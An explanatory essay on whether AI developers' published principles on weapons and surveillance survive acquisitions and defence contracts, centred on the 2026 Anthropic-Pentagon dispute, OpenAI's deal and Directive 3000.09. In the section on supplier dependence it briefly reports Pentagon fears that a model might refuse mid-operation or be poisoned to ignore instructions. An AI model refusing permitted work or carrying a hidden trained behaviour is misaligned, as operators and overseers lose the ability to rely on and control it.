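# Do AI developers' published safety principles survive acquisition and defence contracts?

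## What the principles promise and how armed forces buy AI

Published safety principles are an AI developer's public statements of what it will and will not build, sell or allow. Google DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have all issued such statements, and a few robotics firms have promised never to arm their machines. Several of these texts once ruled out weapons. Since then, some of the companies have changed owner, and most of the AI developers now supply armed forces, chiefly the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War). What happens to a principle after such a change depends a good deal on where the company wrote it down, because the same words can have quite different force in a signed contract than on a website.

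### Five places where a limit can sit

| Limit | What it is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public principle | A general statement of what the developer will not do | The developer alone | Usually nobody as of right; staff, customers and investors can apply pressure | Everyone |
| Usage policy | The rules for customers | Normally the developer alone | The developer, by suspending a customer | Everyone, though exemptions for single customers may stay private |
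| Safety framework | A plan for handling catastrophic risks from the developer's models | The developer alone | The developer, and a regulator where a law makes the plan binding | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Contract term | A clause agreed with one customer | Both parties together | Either party, in court or by ending the contract | Often only the two parties |
| Model-level restriction | A limit built into the model or its filters | The developer, and any customer able to retrain the model | The system itself, by declining the task | Users see refusals; the developer knows the design |

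If a company publishes a ban on weapons work but signs a contract that doesn't include one, the customer can use the product in a weapon without breaking any agreement. Usage policies are easier to enforce because the developer can close an account, but it can also quietly exempt a customer it wants to keep.

Safety frameworks mostly deal with dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. They are not limits on military use, so a developer could follow its framework fully and still sell a model for planning air strikes.

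Model-level restrictions don't depend on anyone noticing a violation. But users can sometimes get a model to do what it first refused, and a developer can give a government customer a version that refuses less.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Many of the promises depend on what "autonomous" means. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this still counts as autonomous when a supervisor is able to override it.

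A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the glossary, a specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the transmitter. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the individual radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch.

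Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". Paul Scharre, who annotated the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), noted that the Pentagon kept this wording in the 2023 revision and that it is central to the US position in United Nations talks. A person need not approve each shot to meet this standard. A commander who decides to launch a Harpy-like weapon over a given area for a given hour has arguably exercised human judgment.

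The directive's main control is a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon completes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise breaks off or prompts for further input. Lawyers must also review it.

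Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The largest exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons.

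People on both sides have misread this arrangement. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the rules prohibited autonomous weapons. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress.

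Companies also use terms of their own, such as Anthropic's "fully autonomous weapons". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, criticised that phrase in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* because "nobody knows what they mean". He did not object to the company's underlying position. His complaint about the wording matters because a supplier and a general can both endorse a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and disagree about whether it covers a Harpy.

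In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than starting afresh. The directive's 2023 version was in force when the developers negotiated their contracts of 2025 and early 2026.

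Decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally makes the decision. The Maven Smart System is the best-known American case. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and flags possible targets, and an officer then decides whether to strike. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven the core of its project to link all the services' sensors and commanders.

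Software like this does not fire weapons, and if it does not count as part of a weapon system, the directive does not cover it. A promise to stay out of autonomous weapons does not cover it either. Many military uses of language models can therefore fall outside both, because the models are well suited to summarising intelligence and drafting plans.

Not everyone accepts the line between autonomous weapons and decision support systems. *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), from another Washington think tank, proposes treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Congress still separates the two categories, but concern there now extends to both. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a senator's letter asking what protections the revised directive would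 include for both autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from decision support systems.

The case for redrawing the line between autonomous weapons and decision support is strongest when human involvement is minimal. An officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject each machine-generated target formally makes the decision, but it is doubtful how much judgment the officer exercises. Still, companies use the existing categories in their promises, and a company that has ruled out only autonomous weapons does not break its promise by selling decision support.

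### The 2018 pledge

The best-known promise about such weapons came from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) and announced it at an AI conference in Stockholm that July. Signatories agree that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". They call on governments to adopt norms and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because those norms and laws do not yet exist, signatories also promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

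The pledge's verbs are broad, and "support" could plausibly cover selling a component or a model to an arms maker, though the text does not explicitly include such sales. But the pledge applies only to weapons that are lethal and that select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes decision support and most other military work. It has no expiry date, withdrawal procedure or means of enforcement, and no provision for the sale of a signatory company.

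More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals signed the pledge, according to a press release from its organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2018). The companies named in the release included Google DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots that signed together with its industrial division, OTTO Motors. The individuals named included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. DSIAC, a Pentagon-funded information service, reported the news under the headline *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* lists Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, as an individual signatory.

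The release does not name Google, although Google had owned DeepMind for four years by then. Dean signed personally and did not commit his employer. Musk also signed personally, and he founded xAI only in 2023. Anthropic did not exist in 2018 either.

### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, reach the US military by several routes. One is the prototype agreement, which Congress has exempted from most ordinary procurement rules. The two sides negotiate terms on data, intellectual property and permitted use more or less from scratch. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to full production without a new competition. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all obtained such agreements in 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

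Where a model runs matters as much as the written terms. A developer can scan requests on its commercial service for signs of misuse and close accounts. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and company staff without clearance cannot read what soldiers ask the model or what it answers. Compliance with a usage policy on such a network depends largely on the customer's good faith, unless the developer has built the policy's limits into the model or has cleared employees with access to the network.

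The Pentagon wants many commercial models on these networks. In December 2025 it opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, to offer them to three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes plans to run models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

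Armed forces also buy AI through resale, in which a defence contractor such as Palantir builds a developer's model into its own product and sells that product to the Pentagon. The developer then has a contract with the contractor and perhaps none with the military, so the developer's limits on use apply to soldiers only if each contract in the chain repeats them.

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for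 future purchases. On safety, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memorandum's seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" adds no limits of its own to those in the law. Hegseth did not define "lawful". The law of war and the Constitution plainly count, but Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite. The memorandum also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and its public text does not exempt the directive. Senators have proposed putting parts of the directive into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not detail what human judgment would consist of.

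Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 coercive and unprecedented.

The president's June memorandum went further than Hegseth's. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. This applies to subcontractors too, so companies cannot avoid it by selling through a reseller. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)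 warns suppliers that these policies will probably become contract requirements.

Hegseth's order targeted usage policies and contract terms. Trump's also affects the model itself, because a developer could no longer tighten the filters on a deployed system without permission. Neither order stops a company from publishing whatever principles it likes, so the published principles could well stay the same while every limit that puts them into practice disappears.

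### What it means for a principle to hold

A principle holds in text if the developer still publishes wording of the same scope after the sale or contract. It holds in practice if the developer's systems are not used for anything the original wording excluded. It holds in full only if both are true. Both tests use the wording from before the deal, since otherwise a company could pass by loosening its rules before signing.

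A company's practice can change while its published principles stay the same, and the reverse can also happen. A company that promised to do no military work and now sells software that ranks targets has broken that promise, even if the promise is still on its website. The same sale would not break a promise that ruled out only autonomous weapons. Deleting a ban on weapons work allows a company to do that work but does not prove that it has.

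Some companies have never been under pressure to break their promises. A maker of warehouse robots that no army has approached gives up nothing by keeping its promise, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if offered a large military contract.

The wording of a company's principles is also much easier to check than whether the company follows them. Archived web pages usually show what a company promised and when the wording changed. The public learns what a model does on a classified network through leaks, court filings and occasional official statements, so a finding that a principle held in practice often means only that nobody has reported a breach.

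## Who should set the limits on military use: the government or the developer

Early in 2026, officials and AI executives argued publicly about whether a company's principles should survive a defence contract, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. One side holds that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use AI, and that developers should supply them within the law. The other holds that a developer may refuse some legal uses, and sometimes should.

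Both sides want limits on military AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants guardrails "tuned for military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that he supports about 98 to 99 percent of the military's potential applications of Claude, PPC Land reported. They disagree about who decides in the remaining cases, where the Pentagon reads the law as permitting something that the developer does not want its model to do.

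### Democratic authority

Michael's main argument in February 2026 was that the government makes the rules: Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. In his view, a company that adds its own restrictions takes over part of that job without anyone having voted for it. "That is not democratic," he told reporters. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth similarly told Amodei when they met that he would let no company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses. Officials also compare models with other military purchases. In the military's view, which Semafor described in January, a developer should have no more say over how its model is used than the maker of a fighter aircraft has over its targets.

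OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with much of this, though he had just signed a Pentagon deal and had reason to defend it. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces long extracts from his answers on 28 February. He did not think unelected leaders of private companies should have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch off the Pentagon's access for breaking the agreed rules, but not over a legal military decision the company disagreed with.

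In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that he had never claimed such power. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this account, a limit in a contract is a condition of sale that both parties know about in advance. The comparison with aircraft partly supports him. Aircraft makers set limits on speed and load, and Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons is partly of that kind, since he says the product is not fit for the purpose. His limit on surveillance is different, because his concern is that a model would be too effective at it.

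Michael's argument also has a gap on autonomous weapons. He objected to company policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", but the rules on autonomy he then relied on were the Pentagon's own regulations, of which Directive 3000.09 is the main one. Officials also do not always intend to wait for Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new headquarters to run the military's drone programmes, starting on 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, but the two officials in charge wrote on 30 November that if legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

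Michael could answer that the defence secretary serves an elected president and that Congress can legislate over both of them, whereas voters have no power over Amodei. That is a good argument about who has the better claim to decide, but it does not establish that elected representatives have considered the uses in question.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thinks it is untenable in the long run for a private company to set these limits and wants Congress to do it, but he says lawmakers are slow. His case for refusal therefore covers the period before they act. Altman defers to the government only in part. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports his pledge that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". OpenAI would therefore also keep some of the decision for itself,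 since it would refuse a legal use based on its own reading of the Constitution.

Michael himself expects developers to exercise judgement in some settings. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him in June 2026 on what he called cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, saying that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential for weaponisation. A company that keeps a model from criminals or foreign hackers does not overrule an elected government, so he is not contradicting himself. But the remark suggests that he does not see a model as an ordinary product whose maker has no further responsibility after the sale.

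### Principles written for an earlier technology

Google's leaders based their case more on how much AI had changed than on the government's mandate. In February 2025 the company removed the ban on weapons work from its AI principles. Explaining the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that AI was a niche research topic when Google wrote the principles in 2018 but had since become "as pervasive as mobile phones", a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations build their own products. They also cited new frameworks from democratic governments and international bodies that companies could draw on, and a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Companies and governments with shared values, they wrote, should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and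 "supports national security".

Hassabis and Manyika described a test for each piece of work instead of fixed exclusions. Google would ask whether the work suited its mission and expertise, was consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and had benefits that substantially outweighed its risks. It would also consider whether a customer needed bespoke research or only widely available technology. They did not say whether a need for bespoke research would count for or against the work, although a company presumably bears more responsibility for a system it builds to order.

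A critic can accept all these facts about AI and still reject the conclusion. A developer whose general-purpose model has billions of users cannot promise that none of them will put it to military use, but it can word its promise carefully and still refuse to sell to weapons programmes. More capable models can also do more damage, so progress since 2018 arguably strengthens the case for limits. Hassabis and Manyika's post does not address this point or mention weapons or surveillance. The frameworks they cited do not fill the gap either. The one Google uses as the basis for its yearly report, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance on managing risk and has no rule about weapons.

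In 2018, after a staff revolt, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later grew into the Maven Smart System. Google has since returned to military work. Michael called Anthropic's dispute "a similar moment" and hoped that Anthropic, too, would drop its restrictions.

### Competition with China and the reliability of current models

The argument from competition is that China and others will build autonomous weapons whether or not American developers help their own side. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said the Pentagon wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and for underwater vehicles, and needs a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists growing threats from adversaries who use AI first among the company's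 reasons for supplying the Pentagon. Altman also thought the industry had treated the military badly. He said developers tell the Pentagon that AI will decide future conflicts and that China is rushing ahead, and then decline to help.

Amodei accepts most of this. He believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and he wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital. He also leaves open the future use of fully autonomous weapons, which he wrote "may prove critical for our national defense".

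His objection is that the frontier models of February 2026 were not reliable enough to power them. He has spoken of a "basic unpredictability" in these models. A model can do well in thousands of tests and then behave strangely in a situation nobody thought to test. If no person is between the model and the weapon, nobody can catch the mistake. On this argument, a country that fields such weapons early gains no advantage over China, because they endanger its own troops as well as civilians.

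Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". Engineers may well make models more predictable, but it is less clear that this would give a weapon a soldier's judgement about when to hold fire. Amodei did not say what level of performance would satisfy him. He says he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

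Michael answered with cases in which a person would be too slow. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, might have 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at. He told Pirate Wires that AI could separate the missile from decoys and choose the interceptor, and he considered the risk low because all this would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. Michael said Anthropic offered an exception for each case, but he rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

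These examples are good reasons not to ban all autonomous weapons, but they concern machines that fire at missiles and drones. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some defences of this kind from its senior review. Existing missile defences can also fire automatically with specialised software, so it is not obvious that they need a model like Claude. The examples provide little evidence about whether such a model should decide to attack people. Michael's objection to negotiating one exception at a time is stronger, since that would give a supplier a say over each new weapon.

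He could also reply that judging reliability is the Pentagon's job. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing before a weapon reaches troops, but it does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when the Pentagon revised it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon knows the conditions in which a weapon will operate, but the developer knows more about how its model fails. Companies rarely tell a large customer that their product is not good enough, so when one does, the customer has some reason to believe it.

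The competition that Hassabis and Manyika cited may make AI less safe. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that, ten days after Google changed its principles, Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He also said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. Hassabis was using the race as a reason to relax a safeguard while warning that it makes safeguards harder to keep, though someone can hold both views if they think a single company cannot slow the race by staying out of it.

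### Dependence on a supplier who can refuse

The Pentagon's fear of depending on Claude grew out of the January 2026 raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had involved its model. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how Michael then imagined a similar operation in which an outage or a refusal triggered by a guardrail put people in the field at risk. Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work, so the military had nothing to replace it with. Michael later raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions.

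Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no kill switch and cannot see how the military uses the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. If this is accurate, nobody at Anthropic could switch Claude off during a raid. A refusal that comes from the model's training is harder to rule out, because it requires no action by anyone at the company. Testing would find some such refusals, but probably not all. This is awkward for Amodei, because if models are too unpredictable to control a weapon, nobody can promise that they will never refuse at a bad moment.

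Michael's own remedy was to buy from several companies on the same terms. "I need redundancy," he said. With other models on hand, one company's refusal would be a nuisance rather than an emergency, and the Pentagon could get that redundancy without asking any developer to give up its limits.

OpenAI's agreement is also hard to reconcile with the fear of refusal. OpenAI said that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other checks around the model, and that it would run and update classifiers to verify that the Pentagon respected its limits. Its officials said that they also decide which requests the models refuse. A classifier that blocks a request during an operation is very close to what Michael feared, and OpenAI appears to have had more ability to block requests than Anthropic did. So dependence can explain why the Pentagon wanted more suppliers, but it doesn't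 fully explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's. Trump's June memorandum against interference by suppliers fits the fear of refusal much better than OpenAI's agreement does.

### The freedom not to sell

In ordinary commerce, a supplier can decline a sale and a customer can go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could do so. He wrote that choosing contractors who share its vision was the department's "prerogative", and that if it dropped Anthropic, the company would help move the work to another provider without disruption. On this view, Anthropic imposed nothing on the Pentagon, which was always free to refuse.

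Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* reports that Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. The accusation has some force while the military has no alternative supplier, as was roughly the case in January 2026, but it weakens as other suppliers arrive.

The government also has legal means to override a refusal. According to Amodei, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. They also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from defence systems on national security grounds. Amodei called the threats contradictory because officials were treating Claude as essential to national security while treating Anthropic as a security risk.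 Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and Anthropic warned that it would set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

Altman called the designation "a very bad decision". His view is a reminder that someone can believe both that governments should decide how to use the weapons they own and that a company may decline to sell them one. So the objection to Anthropic has to be that it wanted to sell its product and still have a say in how the military used it.

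### What "lawful" covers

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" relies on the law to rule out abuses. Amodei argues that the law does not yet do this for surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and without AI, analysts can combine them only slowly and for a few people at a time. According to Amodei, AI can assemble them into a full picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Lawmakers did not have this ability in mind when they wrote the rules, so in his view the legality of such surveillance is little evidence of what the public would accept.

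Michael answered that the country already has robust surveillance laws that went "through the democratic process". According to Gizmodo, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, went further and said that nothing in US law allows the Pentagon to conduct domestic surveillance.

Mulligan and Amodei can both be right only if they mean different things by "surveillance". A lawyer may well say that an agency buying a file from a data broker is not conducting surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, calls the use of such data a legal grey area and writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency is believed to have bought some. Mulligan conceded that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

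Pentagon officials' statements of their intentions are hard to reconcile. The spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass domestic surveillance, but Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". Both men may have been sincere, if neither counts bulk collection of public information as surveillance. In that case, a promise to act lawfully does not tell a developer whether the Pentagon will do what worries the developer.

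Pentagon policy sets many of the limits on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing such weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the published wording does not oblige the department to follow its current policies indefinitely, but OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes the standards as they stood at signing. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the current policy too vague and wrote that the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive "misses an opportunity to add clarity". The White House's June 2026 memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

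The best reply to all this is that somebody has to interpret the law, and that it is the role of courts and congressional committees, not Anthropic, to correct the Pentagon when it gets the law wrong. Altman added that he believes the US government "does its best to follow law and policy". But courts and committees can correct only what they learn about, and they learn little of what happens on a classified network. Trust in the Pentagon's honesty also does not answer Amodei's complaint that an agency could follow the law scrupulously and still do what he fears.

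### Whether refusal changes anything

If a competitor will supply what a developer refuses to, the developer loses business and its refusal may change nothing else. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses. By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

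Altman thinks refusal can make matters worse. According to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman warns Elon Musk’s xAI could tell the Pentagon*, he told staff that another company, which he suggested could be xAI, might tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". By this reasoning, cautious companies have to stay involved, or the least cautious will set the terms. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. A company official said the contract was worth only a few million dollars, against revenue of more than $20 billion, so OpenAI was not doing it for the money.

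Critics answer that each company helps create the gap it complains about. Altman had told staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted on 27 February that if Google and others did the same, Anthropic's model would become very hard to replace. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. If every developer reasons that a rival will accept the Pentagon's terms, all of them may accept terms none of them wanted. Altman would reply that he got his red lines into the contract. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed, calling the added restrictions "window dressing".

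There is some evidence that taking part brings influence. On 2 March OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had agreed to additional wording that rules out any intentional use of the company's system to spy on Americans at home. The wording covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data, which Mulligan had been unable to rule out two days earlier. But OpenAI won this addition after Anthropic had refused, after many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and while critics were urging users to switch to Claude. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms, in which case refusal and participation both contributed to the result.

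The Pentagon also could not replace Claude at once. Trump allowed six months to phase it out, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official told Axios. A leading supplier's refusal therefore has some effect, at least for a while.

The argument about competitors also has less force against someone who objects to taking part in a wrong. If a company believes that mass surveillance is wrong, a rival's willingness to do it is not a reason to join in. Amodei made this type of argument when he wrote that Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's demand "in good conscience". His argument about unreliable weapons depends more on consequences, and it would be weaker if a rival supplied an equally unreliable model.

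### Refusing all weapons work

Some employees and campaigners want developers to have nothing to do with weapons. In their 2018 letter against Project Maven, Google employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Maven analysed drone footage but did not fire weapons, so their objection extended to decision support, a use that Amodei accepts.

People who hold this view doubt that the difference between finding a target and attacking it matters much morally. Ma reports that AI helped the military identify potential targets rapidly during the war with Iran. A promise about full autonomy will not reassure anyone who thinks that a developer shares responsibility for the resulting deaths. People who hold this view can also cite Anthropic's court filing. If the company cannot see what soldiers ask Claude to do, it cannot know whether they respect its two limits, and the only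 restriction it can be sure of is refusing to supply the model.

Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers are closer to this position than the limits it defended against the Pentagon. In February 2026 its usage policy barred customers from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons", as Breaking Defense noted, and the policy's ban on tracking people without their consent also covered battlefield management. Against the Pentagon, Amodei defended only two limits, and the company had said it was willing to adapt the rest of its policy. A campaigner could fairly argue that once a developer starts making exceptions for the military, it soon has few limits left to defend.

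Amodei would reply that democracies need well-equipped armed forces, and that they would be weaker against autocratic rivals if the best developers all refused military work. A developer that abstains also gives up any chance to shape how the military uses AI. OpenAI's one concession to employees who object is that it will not ask them to support Pentagon projects. This spares individual employees from acting against their conscience, but it does not answer anyone who thinks the company should not do the work at all.

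Most recorded dissent in 2026 was milder than in 2018. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI over the Pentagon deal but wrote that "AI has an important role in national security". She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation, which are roughly Amodei's two exceptions. The OpenAI employees who signed the open letter backed Anthropic's refusal, but Anthropic was still offering to supply the Pentagon with nearly everything else.

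### The facts in dispute

Evidence will not settle how much weight a company should give to its own conscience when an elected government wants something else. But the two positions also rest on claims that evidence could confirm or refute:

- How reliably do current models select and engage targets under realistic conditions? If a model did better than trained people at a particular task, Amodei's main objection to that weapon would lapse by his own reasoning. If models fail in ways that tests do not reveal, Michael's confidence in the Pentagon's testing looks misplaced.
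- Can a developer interrupt or weaken a model after delivery? The argument from dependence is strong only if it can, or if the model itself is likely to refuse at a critical moment.
- What does the Pentagon do with purchased data about Americans? If it never analyses such data in bulk, Anthropic's limit would have cost it nothing. If it does, the law permits much of what Amodei fears.
- How quickly can another company replace a developer that refuses, and does it accept weaker limits? A fast replacement on weaker terms would support Altman's case for staying involved.
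- Do the limits that cooperative developers negotiate change what the military does? If they do not, taking part has brought those developers a contract but no influence.
- Will Congress write rules of its own? Michael and Amodei both say that it has the authority to decide. A statute on autonomous weapons and purchased data would leave them much less to argue about, though a developer could still decline to sell for a use that the statute allowed.

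## The view that company promises need outside enforcement

Michael would leave the limits on military AI to the government, and Amodei would let developers keep a few of their own. A third group, which includes campaigners, trade unionists and some AI researchers, trusts neither the government nor developers. They want rules that bind both companies and governments, enforced by someone other than whoever made the promise.

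PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and Privacy International, a London charity, put forward the broadest version of this view in *When algorithms go to war* (2026). They reviewed the military contracts of cloud companies, chip makers and arms producers. They concluded that the technology is outpacing the rules and called for binding international law on military AI and on corporate accountability.

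The argument rests on three premises:

1. A company can rewrite its own principles whenever they get in the way.
2. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping them, especially on classified networks.
3. Refusing a contract is costly, and a less scrupulous rival picks up the work.

If all three are true, a company is likely to break a promise once enough is at stake, and few people will notice.

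### How well the premises hold up

Companies can rewrite their principles, as Google did in February 2025. PAX and Privacy International list companies' abandonment of their own red lines among their main findings. But they deliberately chose the biggest suppliers and did not profile Anthropic, which kept its two limits when the Pentagon threatened it. A promise can therefore hold without outside enforcement. Still, nobody in 2018 could have known which companies would keep their promises, and the argument for outside enforcement holds if promises are unreliable, even if some are kept.

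Writing in Transformer, Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, recalls what Hassabis told a biographer about the sale to Google. Hassabis had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill, but he later decided to focus on building trust with the people in charge. The title of Andreas Kirsch's essay *Trust is not Governance* sums up the reply that personal trust lasts only as long as the people involved stay in their jobs and don't change their minds.

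Governments, like companies, can rewrite their own rules. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January memorandum, argues that letting a board waive testing and contracting processes turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". So a developer that defers to Pentagon policy is relying on rules that the Pentagon can change.

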